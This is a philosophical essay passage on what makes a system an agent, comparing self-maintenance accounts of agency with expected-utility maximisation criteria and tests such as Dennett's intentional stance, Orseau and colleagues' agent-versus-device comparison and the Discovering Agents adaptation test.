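The explanation starts from precariousness. A living system's parts are always decaying, so it persists only if its own activity keeps replacing them, whereas a boulder persists if nothing disturbs it. Some states of the living system and its surroundings therefore allow this activity to continue, and others end it. The organism has to act in certain ways to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and say that it *ought* to act in these ways, for itself and not for an observer. Jonas called existence the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism.

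The account clearly provides a standard that nobody had to choose. A householder can lower a thermostat's setting to 18 degrees, but nobody can make starvation sustain a bacterium by choosing a different standard for it.

But a state that would end a system is not necessarily bad for the system. The facts about metabolism show that the bacterium must take in food if it is to continue. A similar conditional holds for nearly everything that can end. For example, if a puddle is to continue, the sun must not come out. The conditional about the bacterium yields an "ought" only if continuing is the bacterium's goal, and in his remark Jonas asserts that organisms have this goal without deriving it. Defenders reply that an organism, unlike a puddle, does something to stay in existence. This difference seems important, but its force depends on whether there are other things that keep themselves going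 by their own activity and that nobody would call agents.

### Candle flames and hurricanes

A candle flame is the usual example of self-maintenance. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat turns it into the vapour that burns. The hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below. Each process depends on the others and stops soon after they do. A hurricane maintains itself in a similar way. Warm, moist air rises, its vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat strengthens the winds that draw in more moist air from the sea.

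Read to the letter, the 2009 definition seems to admit both. The flame is a network of mutually dependent processes, and by melting wax and drawing in air it changes its relation to its surroundings in ways that help to keep it alight. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, press a similar objection against the whole family of views to which they assign the definition. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, they note, so persistence is too permissive as a sufficient condition for agenthood. (The complaint is a little unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who ask for more than persistence and exclude the thermostat.)

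One good reply is that the flame doesn't make its own wick, whereas a cell makes the membrane and enzymes that channel its reactions. This excludes the flame but is less decisive against the hurricane, which produces its own large-scale structure. A second good reply, which Froese and colleagues quote from Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, would treat the difference as one of degree. On this view, a self-organising system generates at least one constraint on its own activity, and an autonomous one generates more and more of them.

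The other reply is that the flame doesn't regulate anything. A bacterium detects when food grows scarce and changes how its flagella rotate, whereas the flame just burns lower when the wax runs low. Barandiaran and colleagues clearly have regulation in mind, since they describe agents as compensating for deviations from a norm, but their third clause requires only that a change help maintain the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a stricter requirement. They distinguish agency from autonomy and goal-directedness, and argue that agency begins when a self-maintaining organisation adjusts its interactions with its environment in light of possible futures.

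However, a candle can meet the weaker requirement of correction. Chandlers braid many wicks so that the tip curls into the hot edge of the flame and burns away, which keeps the wick from growing too long. The correction is crude and the chandler arranged it, but the flame's own heat carries it out. Anyone who excludes the candle because of the chandler is judging it by where its regulation came from as well as by how the flame keeps itself going.

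### Self-sacrifice

If an agent's norms come from its own survival, actions that end its life are hard to explain. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others is clearly acting. A honeybee usually dies from stinging a mammal. People also risk their lives by smoking, climbing mountains and going on hunger strike, and many kinds of animals exhaust themselves reproducing.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that they don't confine norms to biological survival. The self-sustaining network can consist of habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices, and behaviour can sustain these even when it harms the body. This accounts well for the smoker, whose habit maintains itself while harming him. The soldier might likewise be preserving his identity as a loyal comrade, but the grenade ends his habits and his psychology along with his metabolism, so whatever he preserves isn't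 a process that will continue in him. One could say that the colony is the agent and the bee a part of it, but few people would want to say that of the soldier.

A better reply is that self-maintenance explains how systems with norms arise but doesn't determine what every later norm must be. An organism first has to keep itself going, and some organisms then acquire aims that are unrelated to their survival or conflict with it. This is plausible, but it requires changing the definition, under which a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* only if changes in that coupling help maintain the system. It also makes it less obvious why only a self-maintaining system could have aims of its own, since those aims no longer have to serve its survival.

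### Robots that do not maintain themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency excludes an insect-like robot, although they remark that such a robot already seems to be a minimal instance of agency. The robot may find its way round obstacles for hours, but its casing and circuits don't depend on its walking and would stay intact if it never moved again. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had drawn the same conclusion about machines generally.

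The official reply is that the robot only looks like an agent because its designer or an observer supplies both its boundary and the standard by which it succeeds. Barandiaran and colleagues add that systems which merely optimise an externally fixed function should not serve as models of agency. On their account, being alive is sufficient for being an agent but not necessary. They suggest that a robot without a metabolism could become an agent by having to maintain its own habits and patterns of behaviour.

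Suppose a warehouse robot plans routes, avoids people and looks for another way round when a pallet blocks the aisle. Engineers then give it the ability to replace its own worn parts, and design it to fall apart unless it does so. The robot now has something like a need, but it plans routes exactly as before. If going round the pallet counts as acting now, it is strange that it didn't count before the change. A defender of the definition can reply that going round the pallet now matters to the robot, because it needs to reach the spare parts. That may be true, but the dispute is about whether anything has to matter to a system before it can act, and the definition assumes that something does.

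### Shea on having purposes of one's own

Shea (2026) takes a more moderate position in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*. He argues that AI agents and organisms, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes. These purposes are of fundamentally different kinds, he says, because current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, while organisms act for purposes of their own.

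Shea attributes the difference to how purposes arise. In nature they arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", a synergy he thinks current AI systems lack, even those that have begun to pursue goals that don't match what people want. The bacterium illustrates one form this synergy could take, since swimming to food keeps it alive, which in turn lets it keep swimming.

Natural selection is another candidate for the natural source of purpose. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe the rival view that a trait's function consists in the effects it had during natural selection. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive. They also note that Shea, in earlier work, allowed functions to have more than one source. Training an AI system resembles selection in some ways, because it tends to keep changes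 that improve the system's score. But somebody chose the score, whereas nobody decided what would count as success for bacteria. Shea's contrast between imposed purposes and purposes of one's own therefore has some merit on either view.

He insists that the contrast doesn't rest on biology as such. Appeals to biology can seem parochial, he says, as though carbon were special. An AI system could come to have purposes of its own, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. But this is one path among several, so people could instead keep building more powerful AI systems as tools, while purposes originate only with living things.

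Not every biologist would agree that organisms have purposes of their own. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argues that neither concept belongs in modern evolutionary biology. A bacterium could still have purposes on this view, so long as they play no part in explaining how bacteria evolved, but neither Shea nor Barandiaran and colleagues can take the idea of natural purposes from biology as settled science.

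### Imposed values and internal goals

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, go further than Shea and deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They too begin with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. But they argue that AI systems operate within "pre-programmed objectives", and that their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". They don't rule out artificial agents in future, and they don't think that basic agency requires consciousness.

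Formosa and colleagues argue partly that AI systems are rigid and merely reactive. This argument is weak, because a program with fixed parameters can still detect that a step has failed and try another. Their argument that AI systems' objectives are fixed in advance is more interesting, but it would also rule out the bacterium, which didn't choose its objective either. To count the bacterium as an agent but not the program, they need to say that survival is the bacterium's own objective in some sense that doesn't depend on choosing it. They could base that sense on self-maintenance, but not on whether an objective was fixed in advance.

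They also compare AI systems to people raised under strong oppression, since training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison is apt for their account of full autonomy, which requires values that are authentically one's own and the skills to reflect on them. But it does not support the claim that AI systems lack basic agency, because people raised under oppression may lack personal autonomy and still be able to act, as they do when they cook, argue and go to work.

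In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, whose competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around them, from "agentive" systems, whose capabilities arise from within. They argue that genuine agency requires a system to have internalised its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They also propose an architecture intended to achieve this while keeping human oversight.

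This account does not require the system to keep itself in existence, so the warehouse robot could qualify without its repair kit. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "within" the system. If engineers take a planning program that used to run alongside a model and install it in the same box, they have moved the scaffolding inside without obviously creating an agent. A person who plans the week in a diary has put some of the planning outside, but is still an agent. Xing and colleagues mean more than location, since they want the capabilities to arise through the system's own learning and initiative. But their account still needs a principle for deciding what belongs to the system, which the individuality condition was meant to supply.

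### Where a goal came from and whether the system pursues it

*Machine Intentions* raises the sceptic's question of how an artefact could act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines its purpose. The obvious counterargument is that a goal's origin doesn't determine whether a system is pursuing it now. A doctor may have gone into medicine because her parents insisted, but when she treats a patient twenty years later, she is trying to cure the patient. Likewise, a chess program would choose moves in the same way if its programmers had died, lost interest or produced it by accident.

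*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a more radical proposal, that an agent's autonomy depends on whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of its goals. An agent is acting as a delegate if its owner can revoke or override its goals, but is autonomous from its first step if the owner wrote the goals and kept no authority over them. This view sensibly implies that the remote-controlled car is not autonomous, since its driver keeps full authority. It also implies that an owner could make a system autonomous without changing anything in the system, by giving up the right to overrule it.

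The counterargument is strongest against Formosa and colleagues, who infer that a system only appears to pursue its objectives if those objectives were imposed on it. It has little force against Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account has difficulty with the robots instead. In their account, a system's norms depend on how it maintains itself at present, so a bacterium that came together by chance this morning would have the same norms as one with billions of years of ancestors.

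Shea can accept most of it, because he already grants that AI agents act for purposes and disputes only whose purposes they are. Shea's *Representation and Agency*, summarising a different paper, proposes some unity of purpose as the condition for AI agency, and a system could presumably have that whoever its purposes came from. An AI system that pursues a goal its designers never wanted is an awkward case for him, because nobody imposed that goal in the ordinary sense. Training produced it, but evolution and upbringing produced the doctor's goals too.

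## Rational maximisation of a valuation function

Under the maximisation criterion, whether a system is an agent depends only on how it chooses, so it doesn't matter who supplied the valuation function. The criterion can therefore be used even if the dispute over whose purposes a system serves can't be resolved.

### The formula

To apply the criterion one needs a set of options, a set of outcomes, the probability p(o | a) that option a leads to outcome o, and a valuation function u that gives each outcome a number. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

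EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) u(o).

A system rationally maximises a valuation function u if it always chooses an option with the highest expected value under u. Economists call this value "expected utility".

Suppose a shrew can dig in one place, where it is sure to find 3 grams of food, or in another, where it has a one-in-four chance of finding 10 grams and will otherwise find nothing. If value is measured in grams of food, the expected values are 3 and 2.5, so digging in the first place maximises expected value. But if the shrew needs at least 5 grams to survive the night, and we value survival at 1 and death at 0, the expected values are 0 and ¼, so digging in the second place does. What the shrew should do therefore depends on the valuation function u, which the criterion does not specify.

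Nobody has found such numbers inside a shrew, so it may seem extravagant to assume them. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that sufficiently orderly preferences are enough. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are:

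- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, this doesn't change when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

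Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a valuation function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The proof also suggests how to find the numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a value of 1 and Amsterdam 0, and this person finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a value of ¾. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for choices where the probabilities aren't given. One can derive both the agent's degrees of belief and its valuation function from preferences that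 satisfy his axioms.

### Behaving as if, and computing

These theorems derive numbers from preferences. They show only that such preferences behave "as if" they were maximising an expected value, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it. They give no reason to think that the agent contains the numbers or calculates with them.

Many things might behave this way without calculating. In *The Economic Agent*, the philosopher and economist Don Ross gives the example of starfish, which have no brains but pursue prey and flee predators in highly rational ways, because natural selection has given them dispositions that suit their surroundings. A large firm can likewise follow a strategy that tends to maximise its profits, although no employee or computer has worked out that it does.

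A stricter version of the criterion would require the system to compute the maximum by listing its options, working out the expected value of each and choosing the highest. This would exclude the rock, but also nearly everything else. *Math for AI safety* names the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture, because the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially with their length. Even with only two options at each step, there are more than a billion billion ways to take sixty steps. Neither a bacterium nor a person making tea compares anywhere near that many plans. A game-playing program comes closer, but still examines only a small part of what could happen.

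Defenders of the criterion therefore usually mean the weaker, "as if" version. Unfortunately, everything satisfies it.

### Every policy maximises something

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does, given everything that has happened so far. A history is a complete record of the system's inputs and actions. For any policy π, we can define a valuation function that assigns a history 1 if every action in it is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

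The policy π maximises this function. Whatever the surroundings do, a system that follows π produces a history in which every action follows π, so its expected value is exactly 1. No history is worth more than 1, so no other policy can do better. A rival policy can't even tie with π unless it differs only in situations that never arise, because any real chance of departing from π brings the expected value below 1. (If π involves tossing coins, we can count an action as following π whenever π gives it some chance. Then π still scores 1, though other policies may tie with it.)

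*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that any behaviour can trivially be described as maximising expected value if whole histories count as outcomes. For example, a rock rolling downhill has the policy of moving at each moment as gravity and the slope determine. If we assign a value of 1 to every history in which it follows that policy and 0 to all others, the rock is a perfect maximiser.

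It is hard to exclude the rock on the grounds that it has no options without also excluding the game-playing program. If an option is something a system could do given its exact physical state and the laws of nature, then the program has only one option in each position, apart from any built-in randomness. If we instead count anything we can describe the system as doing, the rock had the option of stopping halfway. To admit the program and exclude the rock, we need a sense of "could" that applies only to things that choose, and we were supposed to use the criterion to identify those things.

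The same construction works for a thermostat whose contacts have welded together, so that the heater never goes off. If a history is worth 1 when the heater is on at every step and 0 otherwise, the broken thermostat achieves the maximum value, while a working one drops to 0 the first time it switches off. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a similar broken thermostat, and add that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They ask what makes such goals meaningless, which the formula does not explain.

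The four axioms don't prevent this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains why Independence doesn't. If outcomes are whole histories, including the actions taken, then two different actions can never lead to the same outcome. Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common, but the lotteries produced by different actions have nothing in common. Transitivity doesn't prevent it either, because the histories a system turns down never become available again, so its behaviour can't reveal a cycle.

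### A valuation of zero

An even simpler valuation function, which assigns zero to every outcome, fits every system. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a program by rewarding it for good results. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. The zero function always meets this condition, because it gives every policy an expected value of zero, so all policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues credit this result to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

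The zero function and the function built out of π are useless for different reasons. The function built out of π is only a copy of the policy, because we must already know what the system does in every situation to write it down. The zero function requires no knowledge of the system, but every possible behaviour maximises it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) remarks that treating something as an agent with any constant valuation leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no substantial predictions.

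Many reward functions can fit the same observed policy, a problem Ng and Russell call "degeneracy". To choose among them, they prefer a function that scores the observed policy as far as possible above worse ones. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which scores all policies the same. The method works in their setting, where rewards attach to states of the world. If rewards could attach to whole histories, however, the reward function that copies the policy would do extremely well by this standard, because it gives the observed policy the highest possible score and gives 0 to any policy that departs from it at the start.

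Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if the rule connecting its inputs to its outputs also changes between at least two settings of the rest of the model. The welded thermostat fails this test because its rule stays the same whatever happens elsewhere. But every system that passes still maximises a constant valuation function, so only the added condition separates non-trivial agents from other systems.

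### What a shopper can't be maximising

The criterion regains some content if we restrict what counts as an outcome. Economists did this in the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s. They took outcomes to be bundles of goods and inferred a buyer's preferences from what the buyer bought at different prices.

Suppose a woman buys apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys one apple and two pears, the bundle (1, 2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, the bundle (2, 1).

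| Day | Prices (apple, pear) | Bundle she buys | What it costs | What the other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

Assume that her valuation function stays the same and that she always prefers more fruit to less. On Monday she could have bought (2, 1) for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on a third apple. She chose (1, 2) instead, so (1, 2) must be worth at least as much to her as (3, 1), and therefore more than (2, 1). On Tuesday she could have bought (1, 2) and a third pear, so by the same reasoning (2, 1) must be worth more to her than (1, 2). These conclusions contradict each other, so nobody who maximises a fixed valuation function and always prefers more fruit would make both purchases.

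The economist Sydney Afriat proved a general version in 1967. Purchases form a cycle like the woman's if they can be listed so that the buyer could each time have afforded the next bundle on the list, and at the last purchase the first bundle, and at least one of these alternatives was strictly cheaper than what the buyer chose. Afriat showed that a finite set of purchases fits some valuation function that gives larger bundles higher values if and only if it contains no such cycle. An observer can therefore check, without knowing what the buyer values, whether a maximiser could have made the purchases.

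The assumption that more is better is essential. Without it, the zero function fits the woman's purchases as well as it fits everything else.

Restricting the outcomes gives the criterion content, but doesn't guarantee that it separates agents from other things. If the outcomes are room temperatures, the welded thermostat is still a perfect maximiser, since it makes the room as hot as its heater can. Passing the test in a market may not show much either. The most basic pattern in consumer theory is that people buy less of a good when its price rises and their real income stays the same. Ross cites a 1962 result by the economist Gary Becker showing that this pattern doesn't depend on anyone calculating rationally, because households with smaller budgets have less to choose from and so consume less.

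### Who chooses the restriction?

The woman at the fruit stall could be choosing consistently if she enjoys buying whatever is expensive. For her, buying a pear when pears are expensive would then be a different outcome from buying one when they are cheap, and a valuation function over fruit and prices together would fit both her purchases.

It is hard to say when such a defence is legitimate. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, yet he doesn't sound irrational. We can remove the circle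 by treating "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" as different outcomes, with the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom.

Filipović then introduces Herb, who wants only the best return on his investment. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about particular pairings. We can remove his circle in the same way, by distinguishing "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". This works for any circle, so if all such distinctions are allowed, no set of preferences can violate transitivity.

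One response is to count whichever distinctions matter to the agent. Filipović argues that this is too permissive, since Herb's distinctions matter to Herb. Broome distinguishes two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This can exclude Herb, but it requires a theory of what it is rational to care about, which the axioms don't provide. Filipović suggests giving up these fine distinctions and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

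Both responses are harder to use in a criterion for agenthood. We can't ask which distinctions matter to a rock without assuming that something might matter to it. Broome's approach would require us to know what it is rational for a bacterium to care about. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a bacterium's survival determines this, but then the maximisation criterion would depend on their account of self-maintenance and no longer be an alternative to it.

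Perhaps the observer is entitled to choose the valuation function. Abel and colleagues think some extra commitment is unavoidable, and they call the choice arbitrary. That seems too strong for the fruit stall, where an economist has good reasons to suppose that people who pay for fruit want more of it. But those reasons come from knowing about people and don't help with rocks. A preference for simple valuation functions would favour the welded thermostat, because "the heater is always on" is about as simple as a goal can be, so the preference may be less neutral than it looks. Another proposal, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, is to choose whichever description predicts best.

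### People who break the axioms

If we do restrict the outcomes enough for the axioms to exclude something, they exclude people. The best-known evidence comes from a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
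|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer L3 to L4, where they will probably win nothing anyway and the larger prize seems worth a slightly greater risk. No valuation function over amounts of money fits both preferences. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

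0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

after we cancel the contribution of the last 66 tickets, which is the same for both lotteries. Preferring L3 to L4 requires exactly the opposite inequality. The two pairs differ only in the prize on those last 66 tickets, which Independence requires people to ignore.

Completeness is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that someone must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A thoughtful person may have no preference here if preferences are judgements. Treating preferences as just patterns of choice makes completeness automatic, because something always gets chosen, but in that sense the rock has complete preferences too.

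Satisficers, as the economist Herbert Simon called them, take the first option they find that is good enough. A woman selling her house may decide to accept the first offer of at least £300,000, although she might get £320,000 by waiting. She isn't maximising the price, but selling a house is clearly an action.

A defender can try to turn the satisficer into a maximiser by giving every sale at £300,000 or more a value of 1 and every other result a value of 0. This fits her decision to stop looking, but it also implies she would be indifferent between the two offers if both arrived on the same morning, which she surely wouldn't be. More plausibly, she dislikes waiting and her valuation function includes that dislike. That may be true of some sellers. For others, the only evidence of the dislike is that they stopped, and an observer can always assume a dislike strong enough to make stopping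 optimal.

We can also count Allais's subjects as maximisers if we distinguish outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than simply winning nothing, and if these are different outcomes, the subjects' choices no longer conflict with Independence. This is quite a reasonable description of how people feel. But each distinction we add to count people as maximisers also makes it easier for other things to qualify. If we add enough of them, we are back to valuation functions on whole histories, which the rock can also be described as maximising.

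### An ideal that agents approximate

Defenders often reply that maximisation is an ideal. Real agents have limited time, memory and attention, so they only approximate it, much as real gases only approximate an ideal gas. Filipović notes that normative decision theorists typically set such limitations aside because they want to know how an ideally rational agent would decide.

This reply accounts for Allais's subjects, but it needs a way to tell how close a system is to the ideal, and that depends on the valuation function. The house seller maximises price poorly, maximises price minus trouble better, and perfectly maximises the function we could build from her own policy. Since we can build such a function for any system, every system meets the ideal perfectly unless we restrict which functions count.

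Falling short of an ideal of rationality is also different from not being an agent at all. If Herb's preferences are irrational, we can criticise him for them and he might change his mind, but it would make no sense to criticise a rock. The standard argument for transitivity assumes that someone with circular preferences is still an agent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original item and less money. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump. This is a good reason not to have circular preferences, but a person can lose money this way only by acting, since each trade is an action.

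Some coherence may well be necessary for agenthood, though much less than the four axioms require. If someone's preferences reversed every second, so that they reached for a cup, pushed it away and reached for it again with no pattern, it would be hard to say what they were trying to do, or whether they were trying to do anything. But coherence is clearly not sufficient, since a clock is extremely regular and is not an agent.

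### Agents that are not whole people

Ross rejects the assumption that economic agents must be people, which made human beings look like counterexamples. He defines an economic agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function", and argues that economists need not identify it with a person. William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern economics, treated the economic agent as only the aspect of a person concerned with "lower" wants, such as material goods. Samuelson tried to do without agents altogether and work from observed demand. Ross says that the agents in applied work today are most often firms and households, and that in international economics they are often countries.

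On this view, inconsistent behaviour shows that we have picked out the wrong agent. When a firm, household or country has circular preferences, economists typically divide it into smaller agents who want different things, such as a chief executive and shareholders, or a husband and wife. We can do the same to a person. Maurice might be several agents, one who hates boredom, one who hates danger and one who hates disgrace. Ross also points out that if agents are just utility functions, as in some parts of economic theory, then a different function means a different agent. A dieter who resolves in the morning to skip dessert and orders it in the evening could then be two successive agents, each of them consistent.

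Ross's view is a good defence of economics against the complaint that people aren't rational. It is less helpful to someone looking for a criterion for agenthood, because we can divide agents as finely as we like. The woman at the fruit stall could be one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday, and neither has been inconsistent, since each has made only one purchase. Dividing the agent therefore makes the criterion trivial, just as dividing the outcomes did.

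Ross can accept this because he wants a concept that helps economists model markets and strategic interaction, and he accepts any division that gives them predictions and explanations. He isn't trying to work out what distinguishes a bacterium from a clock. An economist may model the fruit buyer as two agents, or as a small part of a household, but the woman herself still hands over the money.

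## Telling goal pursuit from mere fit with a goal

If every system fits some valuation function, then fitting one can't be what makes a system an agent. But some fits are much more informative than others, because they let an observer predict what the system will do next. Several attempts to rescue the maximisation criterion start from this difference.

### Dennett's lectern

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The intentional stance treats the thing as rational. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will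 act on those beliefs to further those desires.

The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict a chess player's moves. The player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so assuming that the player wants to win rules out most legal moves, even when it doesn't single one out.

Dennett saw that the intentional stance might apply to too many things. We could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern stays put, just as such an agent would. Dennett answers that these beliefs and desires give us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its psychology to match. So we should attribute a goal only where doing so lets us predict more than a physical or design description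 does.

How much attributing a goal improves prediction seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour from its wiring, while a householder may find it easier to think of the thermostat as wanting the room to be warm. Dennett discusses an extreme version of this worry, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would not need to treat people as rational, so to them people might be no more believers than thermostats are.

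Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, he says, but how well it works is an objective fact.

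This reply is convincing, but it changes the test for attributing goals. Attributing goals doesn't make the Martians' predictions more accurate, so it must be justified because a goal brings many physically different movements under one description. We then need to know how much better that description is than its rivals, and Dennett gives no way to measure this.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a measure. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. An observer then compares how probable each kind of description made the behaviour that actually occurred. By Bayes' rule,

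odds of agent to device afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device).

Orseau and colleagues start from even odds.

Suppose a small robot has learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. It may be heading for the cheese, or it may be a device that repeats a fixed list of turns. Both hypotheses predict the same moves in the familiar maze, so watching it there for longer won't separate them. An experimenter therefore puts it in five new layouts, and in each one records its move at a junction with four exits. If it is heading for the cheese, it should take the best exit with a probability of, say, 0.9, allowing for some mistakes. The old list of turns is no guide to the new layouts, so the device hypothesis gives each exit a probability of 0.25. If the robot takes the best exit all five times, the odds become

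(0.9 / 0.25)⁵ = 3.6⁵ ≈ 605 to 1

in favour of the goal. One wrong exit among the five would reduce them to about 22 to 1, if we assume that the robot's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three exits.

The answer depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. A device that turns towards the strongest smell of cheese might also make each of the five moves with probability 0.9. If the observer gives this device 1% of the prior probability reserved for devices, and gives the other 99% to the fixed list of turns, the odds in favour of a goal are only about 86 to 1. They can never exceed 100 to 1, however many layouts the robot solves, because each success is as probable if the robot follows smell as if it has the goal. This is awkward, since a bacterium finds food in much the same way and most people would call it an agent.

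In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give shorter descriptions more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. This deals well with valuation functions that merely copy a system's policy. Such a function takes at least as long to write down as the policy, so the agent description gains nothing over the device description. But a device description can also contain a planning program together with its goal, so the advantage of describing something as an agent never exceeds the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, but then everything may look like an agent, because planning would go unpenalised in agent descriptions. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but there is no obviously correct size for them, and the paper's subtitle accordingly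 calls its definition of agency "relative".

The experiments used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted to whatever was in front of them and to their own last move. The scores below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score is better. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path through the grid | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
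|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A system can be quite a poor maximiser and still pass as an agent, since the one that took the roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The system that switched goals passes only because Orseau and colleagues used a model in which agents sometimes do so. Without that allowance, its score as an agent is 92.1, and it looks like a device.

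Two of the other verdicts are less impressive. Orseau and colleagues say that the wall-follower's simple turning rule makes it unnecessary to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment never compared that goal with the rule. The method also has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices, so it classifies the random path as a device's, with a probability of 92 per cent, although neither description predicts the path well.

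### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for stopping the water, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They add that if a system makes only a single two-way choice, the description of its policy is already so short that citing a goal can't shorten it. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

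They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so if the mouse heads right it ends up on the right with probability 0.75 and slips to the left otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it heads only a quarter of the time, these two figures change places. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will now head left. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would have done just as well before the change, but it will go on heading right.

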